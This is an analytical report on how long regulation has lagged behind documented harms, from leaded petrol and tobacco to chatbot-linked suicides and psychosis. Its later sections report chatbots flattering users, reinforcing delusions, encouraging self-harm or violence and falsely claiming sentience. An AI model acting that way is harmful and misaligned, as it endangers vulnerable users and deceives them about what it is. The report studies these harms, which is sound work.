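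The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe. While measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, Patterson had found that modern lead contaminated almost everything in the laboratory. Patterson and colleagues concluded that people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors. When a journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's 1965 paper, Kehoe recommended publishing it because its errors "must be faced and demolished". But Patterson lost two research contracts after turning down money from Ethyl.

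The phase-out began because lead ruins catalytic converters. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required much cleaner exhaust, and General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, planned to meet the requirement with converters and so needed unleaded petrol. In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages. It justified the order on health grounds as well, partly in case someone invented a converter that tolerated lead. Ethyl and DuPont persuaded a panel of judges to set the order aside, but in 1976 the full appeals court restored it, ruling that the law let the agency act before anyone had proved actual harm.

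The EPA's binding order came in 1973, 49 years after the refinery deaths. A ban on leaded petrol for road vehicles took effect 23 years later, in 1996, by which time the average young child's blood lead had fallen to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre. Herbert Needleman's study linking lead in children's teeth to lower IQ appeared in 1979, so it cannot have prompted the order.

Needleman and Kovarik are severe critics of the lead industry, and Needleman spent years defending that study against accusations from scientists and lawyers who worked for the industry. But their account of the 1920s rests largely on surviving letters, the conference transcript and a confidential history that DuPont wrote in 1936. Their argument is weaker on how much of the 49 years to blame on the companies, because the government could have paid for independent research at any time after 1926 and chose not to. Countries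 also moved at different speeds. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, Japan was the first to regulate the additive, and Britain lagged behind both Japan and the United States.

### What tobacco companies' files can prove

Internal records can show what a company knew and when. Proctor, in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link*, quotes a research director at Lorillard, an American cigarette maker, who wrote in 1946 that there was "just enough evidence" to justify suspecting that tobacco contributed to cancer. In 1953 a chemist at R. J. Reynolds reviewed the research for senior managers and reported that studies of patients were confirming the link. That summer another company secretly paid for animal tests to find out whether the tobacco or the paper was causing cancer, and the tests showed that it was the tobacco.

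The files can also show intent. In December 1953 the heads of six large American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and planned a campaign to dispute the evidence. *Inventing conflicts of interest* (Brandt, 2012) describes how the industry created a scientific controversy by funding academics. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document shows that companies knew their voluntary agreements on labels and marketing did not work but promoted them anyway to head off binding rules. A company rule that looks like an early hazard norm may therefore delay a stronger one.

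Proving that a campaign succeeded is much harder, but the industry occasionally measured this itself. In 1973 its trade association hired researchers to question audiences before and after they watched one of its films. The share who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fell from 74.9% to 57.1%. This is good evidence that the film had an immediate effect, but not that viewers still doubted the link a year later. Landman and Glantz (2009) found that a Philip Morris strategy known as "sand in the gears" delayed an EPA risk assessment by two and a half years, until December 1992.

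No document can show how soon governments would have acted if the companies had been honest. According to *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer*, an American expert group had concluded by 1957 that smoking caused lung cancer "beyond a reasonable doubt". But in 1960 only a third of American doctors called smoking a major cause, and nearly half of them smoked. Some of the early doubt had nothing to do with the industry. *Medicine and the Public* describes how a British study published in 1947 carried little weight because doctors did not yet trust arguments based on statistics. Governments could also accept the science without acting on it. *Promoting smoking and fighting cancer in Australian migrant newspapers, 1930–60* recounts that in 1960 Australia's health minister released the findings on cancer and said that smoking was a matter "for private decision".

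The company files available to the public are also a biased sample. The tobacco papers came out through whistleblowers and lawsuits, and the asbestos papers through a bank's claim over a skyscraper. Nobody has forced a comparable release from the makers of early X-ray tubes. Concealment may therefore look more typical of some industries than others only because lawsuits exposed their files.

White phosphorus is the clearest evidence against concealment as the main cause of delay. Bryant & May hid 17 cases of phossy jaw, but doctors had published the cause of the disease half a century earlier. Companies can lengthen a lag by controlling evidence, but it can be very long even when they don't.

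### Regulators, substitutes and lawsuits

Having a regulator already in place did not always save time. It did with thalidomide, which the FDA kept off the American market while West Germany, which had no licensing system, let it be sold. But Britain already had factory inspectors when one of them warned about asbestos in 1898, and its first rules on asbestos dust still took 33 years.

A regulator's powers seem to matter more than its existence, especially the power to demand proof of safety. In 1925 the Public Health Service could hold a conference and make recommendations, but in practice doctors had to prove that leaded petrol was dangerous. In 1960 Frances Kelsey could delay thalidomide because its maker had not shown that it was safe. If petrol additives had needed similar approval in 1923, Midgley's admission that there were no experimental data would probably have stopped sales.

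A ready substitute helped bring about bans on white phosphorus matches, since several large countries acted only after a safer strike-anywhere match existed. Lead in petrol also had a substitute, but this made no difference for 50 years. In October 1921 Midgley drove from Dayton to Indianapolis on petrol blended with 30% alcohol, which prevents knock as lead does. By April 1925 he was telling chemists that lead was the only material available. A US Commerce Department report, printed days before the Washington conference, noted that about two dozen other industrial countries routinely used alcohol blends.

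Kovarik treats this as proof that lead was unnecessary. Lead was technically unnecessary, but the cost of doing without it is less certain. Midgley thought that alcohol made from farm waste would cost two dollars a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company told a member of the 1925 committee that alcohol could be made for 10 to 20 cents. Lead began to disappear when a powerful industry needed it gone, which suggests that who would profit from the change matters more than whether a substitute exists. The Diamond company's patent on the safer match also fits this explanation. The vinyl chloride limit of 1974 showed that a substitute isn't always necessary.

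Lawsuits and insurance should shorten the lag by making injuries expensive. Germany's X-ray rules of 1903, which followed a doctor's conviction, fit this claim. Asbestos is a counterexample. American insurers refused to cover asbestos workers, which protected the insurers but did not reduce the dust, and Britain's largest asbestos firm paid very little in compensation. Liability was slow to affect the tobacco industry. According to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*, the American settlement of 1998 closed three of the industry's research bodies, more than 40 years after the Plaza Hotel meeting.

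### Laws passed after disasters

A *focusing event* is a sudden, visible harm that puts a hazard on the political agenda. In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin challenge the simple story that a tragedy produced the 1938 drug law. Scholars have credited laws to events as different as Upton Sinclair's meatpacking novel *The Jungle*, the sudden gas leak at Bhopal in India, and epidemics that built up slowly. This category is so broad that almost any law has a tragedy before it.

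The demand for a new drug law predated the elixir deaths. According to *Part II*, FDA's history of its own powers, the agency sought broader powers after Franklin Roosevelt's election, with help from journalists and consumer groups. The deaths changed what the bill required and probably sped up the last stage of its passage.

Officials may also have used disasters to push for new rules. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of a later book by Carpenter, says he documents how FDA staff worked to exploit openings to expand their influence. On this view, a disaster leads to new rules only if someone is ready to use it. That fits Britain in 1982, when the documentary about Alice Jefferson revived recommendations an inquiry had already made. It doesn't fully explain 1938, because the same officials were already seeking the bill during the dinitrophenol deaths, and it didn't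 pass then.

The timing of a law also doesn't show whose interests it served. In *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap set out three competing explanations for the growth of federal regulation, only one of which is protecting the public.

A fair test would start with disasters and count how many led to lasting laws. Leaded petrol would count against the theory. The refinery deaths made front pages, and officials banned sales within weeks, but the publicity was about acute poisoning in factories. Once the companies made the factories safer, the visible harm largely stopped, while the slow poisoning of the public had hardly begun. A focusing event can therefore prompt quick action on a visible harm but very little on a less visible harm from the same product.

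### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, proposed a more general reason for late rules. A new technology is easy to change, but too little is known about its harms to justify controlling it. Once the harms are clear, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow". By then, companies have invested in the product and other people have come to depend on it.

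Leaded petrol fits the later part of this explanation well. In 1925 Ethyl could suspend sales quickly, but within about ten years most American petrol contained lead. The early part fits badly, because experts knew that lead was a cumulative poison and said so before sales began. They lacked proof that small amounts in the street would hurt people. Whether "too little is known" therefore depends on how much proof a government demands, and from whom.

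Collingridge saw ways to manage the problem. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, these included keeping several technologies available and preferring those that are easy to reverse. Collingridge also warned against letting a few experts dominate a field, a danger Genus and Stirling call the "Kehoe problem". Some critics object that Collingridge separates technology too sharply from society, as if a product developed first and people reacted to it afterwards. Genus and Stirling add that Collingridge never explained how to decide who counts as affected, or how those people could gain real influence.

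*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, argues that history refutes the extreme form of the dilemma. New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways that regulators can predict, such as by releasing a known pollutant. Nuclear power and aviation became fairly safe even though their risks were hard to calculate, because a small number of expert operators built in several layers of protection. The article predicts more delay when a technology causes harm in a newly discovered way, and trouble when the harm depends heavily on how people choose to use a product, as with smartphones and driving.

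The older cases partly support this. Radium in bone was a new kind of injury. Low-level lead poisoning was effectively new too, because doctors had thought such small amounts harmless. But white phosphorus is evidence against it, because doctors understood the cause of the jaw disease almost from the start. Controlling a hazard late can also cost less than people expect, as it did with vinyl chloride.

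### Which causes hold up

The table compares ten lags with seven of the proposed causes. "Yes" marks a condition that should have shortened the lag, and "late" means the condition appeared only towards the end of the lag. The table omits units of measurement because they matter only for numerical limits, and liability because the records are too patchy. The asbestos lag runs from the first warning, and the petrol lag from the publicised deaths of 1924. The others run from the first documented injury of the relevant kind.

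| Injury and rule | Lag in years | Quick harm | Distinctive injury | Influential victims | Open evidence | Regulator with power | Ready substitute | Focusing event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir poisoning, US drug law | Under 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Vinyl chloride liver cancer, US limit | Under 1 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thalidomide birth defects, US drug law | 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
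| Vinyl chloride bone disease, US limit | 10 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Late | No | Late |
| Thalidomide birth defects, West German licensing law | 15 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dial painters' bone disease, US body limit | 19 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Asbestos lung disease, British dust rules | 33 | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| X-ray injuries, international dose limit | 38 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
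| Lead poisoning from petrol, US limit | 49 | Partly | Partly | No | No | Late | Yes | Yes |
| White phosphorus jaw disease, British ban | 63 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |

How long an injury takes to appear and how influential its victims are were the weakest explanations for why the lag varied. One of the fastest rules dealt with a cancer that takes 20 years to appear, and the most influential victims had one of the longest waits for protection. A substitute was available in both fast and slow cases, so availability alone doesn't explain the difference.

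The best-supported causes are a distinctive injury and a regulator with real power, because each is supported by a comparison in which much else stayed the same. The first comparison is between mesothelioma and lung cancer, and the second is between the United States and West Germany, although the Germans had less reason to hurry once thalidomide was off the market. The evidence also supports company control of evidence as a cause of specific delays, such as the two and a half years that Landman and Glantz found, but how much it contributed to a 49-year lag is unknown.

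The three fastest rules all followed a distinctive injury, public evidence and heavy press coverage, so these cases can't show how much each factor mattered. The factors probably aren't independent, since a strange and obvious injury attracts reporters and is hard to hide. All three rules were also American and came between 1938 and 1974, so something about the federal government in that period might explain part of their speed. Separating these causes would require cases where only some of them were present, such as a distinctive injury with public evidence that newspapers ignored. White phosphorus in the mid-nineteenth century may come closest, but one case can't settle the question.

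## Evidence that chatbots have injured people

People have blamed chatbots for suicides, delusions, a killing and a poisoning. The conversations survive in many of these cases, so investigators have a far better record of exposure than they had for any asbestos worker or dial painter. But they can't tell from a conversation what would have happened to the person without the chatbot.

### The first documented injury

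Warnings about chatbots are much older than ChatGPT. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords and turned them into questions, much as a psychotherapist might. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Weizenbaum was surprised that users found the program comforting and empathetic. In a 1976 book he warned that even brief contact with it could produce delusional thinking in normal people.

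In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how patients use chatbots. The conversations seem real, and few people understand the technology behind them, which leaves room for paranoia.

An earlier incident, from December 2021, is a poor starting date for injuries. Jaswant Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II, after talking to a companion chatbot on the app Replika. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) lists the break-in among the incidents that drew attention to such chatbots. But police stopped Chail before he hurt anyone, and the public learned about the chatbot only from court hearings in 2023.

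In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a father who had been talking to a chatbot on the app Chai. The chatbot had reinforced his suicidal thoughts, and his widow blamed it for his death. The evidence came mainly from one family, but it is enough to count the case as a first documented injury.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long romantic exchange with a chatbot on Character.AI. His death is relatively well documented, partly because his mother sued.

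March 2023 is the best starting date for measuring lags. Requiring a named victim and court documents would move the start to 2024, and requiring a case report in a medical journal would move it to 2025. The choice changes the lag by up to about two years, which is small compared with the lag for asbestos but large for a technology this new.

### Deaths linked to ChatGPT

*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, by Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, describes three cases from 2025. In April, 16-year-old Adam Raine died by suicide in California after exchanging more than 3,000 messages with ChatGPT about his mental health and suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT allegedly helped him prepare. The same month, a man with schizophrenia and bipolar disorder died in a confrontation he had sought with police. ChatGPT had claimed to be a woman whom OpenAI had killed and told him he should be angry. In August,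 a 56-year-old former technology worker killed his mother and then himself. Some of ChatGPT's replies had appeared to support his belief that she had poisoned him and was secretly monitoring him.

Fraser and colleagues call such incidents "sentinel events". The cases show plausible ways a chatbot could seriously harm a vulnerable person, but they don't establish that chatbots generally cause such deaths. Fraser and colleagues think the true number is higher, because coroners and doctors rarely record whether someone had been using a chatbot.

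### What doctors have recorded

Physical injuries are the easiest to attribute. Health Tech World's *Journal warns against using ChatGPT for health* (2025) reports that a 60-year-old man took sodium bromide for three months after asking ChatGPT about cutting out table salt. He developed bromism, a form of poisoning that doctors knew well in the early twentieth century. The main uncertainty in his case is what ChatGPT had advised, because a blood test can detect bromide, whereas no comparable test exists for a delusion.

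*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025), one of the first detailed psychiatric reports, describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had never had psychosis before, but PsyPost's *Harrowing case report details a psychotic resurrection delusion* adds that she took prescribed stimulants and had been awake for 36 hours, either of which can contribute to psychosis without chatbot use.

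Later reports have similar complications. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages with a chatbot, going back three months. Some of the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. When she reached hospital she had delusions of grandeur, but she also had a slight fever and had been confused and unable to sleep for a week, so doctors had to look for a physical illness as well.

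*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man treated for mania that followed drug use. A chatbot had agreed with his delusions and contradicted medical advice, but Shah and Morrin considered it one of several factors and not the main cause. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who was already ill with psychosis. He had improved little after six weeks of medication, and his parents reported that he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot.

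Case reports can't show how often this happens, so two teams turned to hospital records. Østergaard's team searched the notes of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in central Denmark for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", along with 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had generated. The search covered September 2022 to June 2025 and found matches for 126 patients. For 38 of them, two assessors agreed that chatbot use might have done harm. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves, and five had eating disorders.

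In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg", because the search could find only what staff had written down, and nobody had systematically asked patients about chatbots. The number of such notes rose over time, but Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. The university says the study doesn't show that chatbots caused the harm.

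The newest study, from October 2026, covers 215,712 people who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. According to *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (Psychiatric News, 2026), the researchers classified 28 of them, or about one in 7,700, as having AI psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded use of generative AI. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, also identified 17 patients with psychosis whose interactions with AI seemed neutral.

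Twenty-four of the 28 cases of AI psychosis came after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT known for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user. The timing is weaker evidence against GPT-4o than it looks. More of the study period fell after the release than before it, so about 16 cases would have come after it at a steady rate. More people were also using chatbots by then, and doctors had heard more about AI psychosis.

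### Reading the conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 users who, according to themselves or their families, had suffered psychological harm. An AI model labelled the messages with 28 codes, such as "expresses suicidal thoughts". The researchers checked a sample of 560 messages by hand and agreed with the model almost as often as they agreed with one another.

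The 19 users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. When users mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbots usually acknowledged their feelings, but in a few cases encouraged self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them about a third of the time. One user died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

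Conversations ran much longer after either side expressed romantic interest. Moore and colleagues note that romance might keep people talking, or that people who talk for longer might be more likely to reach the subject. They also excluded logs without signs of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users. The 80% figure therefore describes conversations that went badly, and it's unclear how much lower it would be for those that went well.

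UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study with Stanford that will compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records. The comparison might show whether symptoms began before or after heavy chatbot use.

### OpenAI's figures on users in distress

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress. The percentages below come from its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the last column applies them to Fraser and colleagues' figure of roughly 800 million users.

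| Sign | Share of users active in a given week | Number of users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These figures are shares of users, not conversations. Fraser and colleagues mistakenly describe the 0.15% for suicidal planning as a share of "interactions". OpenAI published lower figures for messages, of which 0.05% contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% showed possible psychosis or mania. The groups in the table overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

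OpenAI also warns that its system flags some people wrongly. When a condition is rare, even a small error rate can greatly inflate the count. Suppose that 500 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania and the system detects 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, that adds about 300 people. The system would flag 700 per million, or 0.07%, and three in seven of them would be false positives.

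Even a perfect count would measure distress among users regardless of its cause. About 3% of people experience psychosis at some point in their lives, so a product with 800 million users will have many who are ill for other reasons. OpenAI gave no comparison with people who don't use ChatGPT, or with the same users before they started using it.

### Surveys and a trial

In Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how common AI psychosis is by asking readers about people they knew. He didn't tell them the subject beforehand, so that people who knew of a case would not be more likely to respond. The 4,156 respondents reported 77 cases among their families, co-workers and 100 closest friends. Alexander assumed each respondent was describing about 150 people, or 623,400 in all, which gives about one case per 8,000. Since chatbots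 had been popular for only about a year, he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to one in 10,000.

The estimate depends heavily on the figure 150. Alexander tested the method by asking the same readers how many people close to them were named Michael or had an identical twin, and their answers roughly matched the known rates. That makes 150 a reasonable guess, but people know a friend's name more reliably than a friend's mental state.

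Many of the cases were also mild or had another possible explanation. Of the 60 people whose cases Alexander could classify, 19 already had a psychotic illness and another 19 had a major risk factor, such as drug use. Sixteen had picked up strange ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal. The remaining six had become fully psychotic, and respondents mentioned no earlier problem. Counting only those six, Alexander puts the rate at about one in 100,000 a year.

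Alexander's looser rate is close to the one in 7,700 that the Vanderbilt researchers found over more than three years, although their patients were all receiving mental health care and should have been at much higher risk. This is probably because the medical records missed most cases and because many of Alexander's cases would not have counted as psychosis in a hospital.

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) summarises two studies by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that linked prolonged daily use to greater loneliness, less socialising and more emotional dependence. The most isolated participants accounted for these results. One study was a randomised trial, but it randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not the hours of use. Lonely people may have chosen to talk for longer, so the trial doesn't show that heavy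 use made them lonely.

### Testing the replies

Researchers can study a chatbot's replies without putting a patient at risk. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes a test of three versions of ChatGPT. The researchers entered 79 statements typical of psychosis and 79 neutral ones of similar length and language into each version, and two clinicians rated the 474 replies. The odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times higher for the psychotic statements with the free version, and the risk was about nine times higher with GPT-5 Auto, a newer paid version.

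Odds can make a difference sound larger than percentages do. If 5% of replies to neutral statements were inadequate, odds 43 times higher would make about 69% of replies to psychotic statements inadequate, or 14 times as many. That would still be a very poor result, and the researchers called the rate of inadequate replies unacceptable for every version they tested.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that newer versions improved. Clinicians found that an updated GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about psychosis and similar problems (in a sample of 677), and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm (in a sample of 630). However, OpenAI set the standard for a good reply, with advice from clinicians, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time.

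Most tests are also much shorter than the conversations in the reported cases. Morrin and colleagues note that many stop after about five turns, while harmful conversations can run to hundreds of exchanges over days or weeks. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that safeguards could fail in long conversations. OpenAI later published a test in which an August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave worse answers about suicide and self-harm as conversations grew longer, while an October version stayed fairly stable. *DelusionEval* (2026), which introduces a newer test, says that collections of ordinary chats don't capture how vulnerable people use chatbots over long periods.

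Even a realistic test measures only the chatbot's reply, and the harm can also depend on who reads it. A bad answer may do no damage to a sceptical reader, and a conversation that looks harmless may keep an unwell person awake all night.

### How a user and a chatbot could reinforce each other

Dohnány and colleagues propose that delusions can grow through a feedback loop. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their coworkers may be plotting against them. The chatbot is likely to treat the suspicion as reasonable, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The user takes this as independent confirmation and writes back with more certainty. Because the chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, the stronger claim makes its next reply more likely to agree.

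Friends would often interrupt this process by disagreeing or changing the subject. People with psychosis are more isolated than average and tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence, so Dohnány and colleagues expect them to be especially vulnerable. The title of their paper refers to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which two people share a delusion. Alexander notes that the person who picked up the delusion from the other usually recovers once the two are separated. If chatbot cases work the same way, some patients should recover when they stop using the chatbot. Doctors could check whether they do.

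To test the idea, Dohnány and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini play both the user and the chatbot. They wrote five user profiles with different degrees of paranoia and six chatbot styles, and ran each of the 30 pairings ten times. All 300 conversations began with the user worrying about not being invited to lunch with their team. Another copy of GPT-4o-mini then rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10.

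In conversations between a chatbot and a user simulated by a language model, a more paranoid message from one side tended to lead to a more paranoid message from the other, even after the researchers allowed for how paranoid each side had already been. The simulated user's effect on the chatbot (a coefficient of 0.52) was stronger than the chatbot's effect on the simulated user (0.37). The experiment shows that two language models can make each other more paranoid, but no human took part, and the researchers had instructed some of the simulated users to be paranoid. Dohnány and colleagues say that much of their proposal is speculative. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) also blames a combination of sycophancy and the user's vulnerability, and calls this explanation provisional.

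### Does the chatbot cause the illness or make it worse?

The clinical evidence suggests that chatbots more often worsen an illness than start one. The Vanderbilt researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of their 28 cases and had rarely triggered new ones. In another 21%, the delusion was about the chatbot. Delusions about technology long predate chatbots. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 account of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them.

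The samples may exaggerate this pattern, because researchers who search psychiatric records will mostly find people with psychiatric problems. The Vanderbilt figures also include many people whose illness was new. First episodes made up 61% of the AI psychosis group, about twice the 29% among patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded use of it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, thinks people in the early stages are vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them. A chatbot could give them a wrong one at that stage.

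Alexander suggests that the distinction between cause and effect may be misleading. In bipolar disorder, lack of sleep can set off mania, which then prevents sleep. A strange belief might similarly cause excitement and sleeplessness, which make the person more prone to strange beliefs. A chatbot that slightly strengthened the first belief could contribute to a severe episode in someone who might otherwise have stayed well.

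Making an existing illness worse is also an injury. Even if early X-ray doctors had been right to blame burns on patients' unusual sensitivity, the X-rays would still have caused the burns. If chatbots mainly harm people who are already vulnerable, that affects whom to protect more than whether protection is necessary.

### Evidence that chatbots help

Some people benefit from chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which symptoms fell significantly more among American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders who used a generative AI chatbot than among those on a waiting list. A waiting list is a weak comparison, because people may improve simply from getting attention or expecting to get better. The result also doesn't necessarily apply to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, which nobody supervises as part of a treatment.

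In the Danish records, 32 patients seemed to use chatbots constructively for their mental health, for instance to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely, while chatbots might have harmed 38. Staff may have been more likely to write down benefits than harms, or the reverse, so these numbers don't show that the two are nearly equal. Østergaard remains unimpressed by the trials of chatbot therapy so far. Dohnány and colleagues note that some users say chatbots made them happier or reduced their suicidal thoughts. As with accounts of harm, nobody knows how these people would have fared without the chatbot.

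### Why counting deaths can't settle the question

If ChatGPT has 800 million users and they die by suicide at an ordinary rate of about 9 per 100,000 a year, then about 72,000 of them would die by suicide each year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of those people will have discussed suicide with ChatGPT shortly before they died, so their families would find distressing conversations whether or not the chatbot had made any difference.

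The table shows how little the total would change under several other assumptions.

| Assumption | Deaths a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT has no effect | 72,000 | 0 |
| It raises the risk by 1% for everyone | 72,720 | +720 |
| It lowers the risk by 1% for everyone | 71,280 | −720 |
| It multiplies the risk by ten for 100,000 users and has no effect on the rest | 72,081 | +81 |
| It has no effect, but the ordinary rate is 9.1 per 100,000 | 72,800 | +800 |

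An extra 720 deaths would be a disaster, and many times the number of publicly reported cases. Yet raising the assumed ordinary rate from 9 to 9.1 would add more deaths than that to the expected total. Nobody knows the ordinary rate for ChatGPT's users that precisely, because it depends on their ages, countries and health. Chance alone would also move the total by a few hundred from year to year.

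A 1% reduction would be just as hard to detect and would leave even less of a record, because people whom a chatbot helped keep alive don't appear in inquests or lawsuits. ChatGPT could therefore prevent more suicides than it causes even as the list of deaths linked to it grows. It could also cause hundreds of deaths that nobody connects with it.

A large risk to a small group would be easier to detect if researchers knew who was in the group. The 100,000 users in the table's fourth row would normally have 9 deaths a year, and a tenfold risk would raise that to 90. The increase would be obvious within the group but would add only about 0.1% to the total for all users. Merewether's asbestos survey worked in a similar way, because he could separate workers with 20 years' exposure from recent recruits.

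Nobody yet has such data for chatbots. Psychiatric Times (October 2025) reported that no one had systematically monitored chatbot harms. Dohnány and colleagues suggest a central reporting system like Britain's "yellow card" scheme for side effects of medicines. This would collect warnings sooner but, like the reports for medicines, would not show how many users had stayed well.

Morrin and colleagues propose that doctors report suspected cases, ask patients to donate their conversations and link those conversations to hospital records. Researchers could then see whether a person's sleep, certainty or behaviour changed as the conversations went on. To measure the risk, they would also need the same information from similar people who used chatbots less or not at all. The records would have to begin before the heavy use, because people may turn to a chatbot when they are already becoming ill.

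## Rules for chatbots so far, dated by the same method

New York adopted a law on companion chatbots in May 2025, 26 months after the first documented injury, a suicide in Belgium reported in March 2023. The lags below run from that report to the month when a company or government adopted a rule, which may be well before the rule took effect. Counting from Sewell Setzer's death in February 2024 would shorten each lag by 11 months. The first case reports in medical journals came out later in 2025, after New York adopted its law, so counting from them would make New York's lag negative.

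### What OpenAI and Character.AI changed

Several of the suicides and delusions blamed on ChatGPT date from the period of GPT-4o, which strongly simulated emotion and attachment. Fraser and colleagues recount that OpenAI later toned these features down, then restored them with stricter safeguards after users protested that they had lost something they cared about.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. Over the next two months, the company introduced parental controls, announced a system for predicting which users are under 18, and, in October, updated ChatGPT to respond better to signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance. It also planned to move severely distressed users to a less emotive model, alert parents when a child seemed to be in acute distress, and involve emergency services if the parents could not step in. The October update is a company rule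 with a lag of 31 months.

Fraser and colleagues consider OpenAI's safeguards the most sophisticated attempt so far to address unhealthy relationships between users and chatbots, as opposed to single bad replies. They also suspect that the safeguards help OpenAI reduce its legal exposure and justify features that keep people talking. The timing fits that suspicion but doesn't prove it, since a company that only wanted to prevent more deaths would also have acted after learning of the earlier ones. Whatever its motive, OpenAI can change the safeguards when it likes, and outsiders see little of how it applies them.

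Character.AI went further in November 2025, 13 months after Setzer's mother sued, when it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its chatbots. The lag, measured by the same method, was 32 months. By February 2026 Meta had also shut minors out of its chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). Both companies acted before any American chatbot law required them to. Whether such a ban works depends on how well the company can tell a user's age.

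Outsiders have tested one set of company safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) describes as the default mode for users under 18. Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts entered before and after the launch. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, as OpenAI had promised. But no parental alerts arrived when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Some protections had worsened since the launch.

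The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, a group that campaigns for children's safety online and told parents to keep teenagers off ChatGPT. But early in 2026 the group had joined OpenAI in proposing a California ballot measure to protect users under 18, which critics saw as a way of avoiding stricter rules. The institute's test shows that anyone willing to pose as a teenager can check ChatGPT's replies and alerts. Measuring how often the alerts fail for real families would require OpenAI's records.

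### The first binding rules

New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine at the start of a conversation and every three hours after that. Companies must also have a way to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to a crisis service. Utah had passed a law in March 2025, but it covers only chatbots that offer mental health support.

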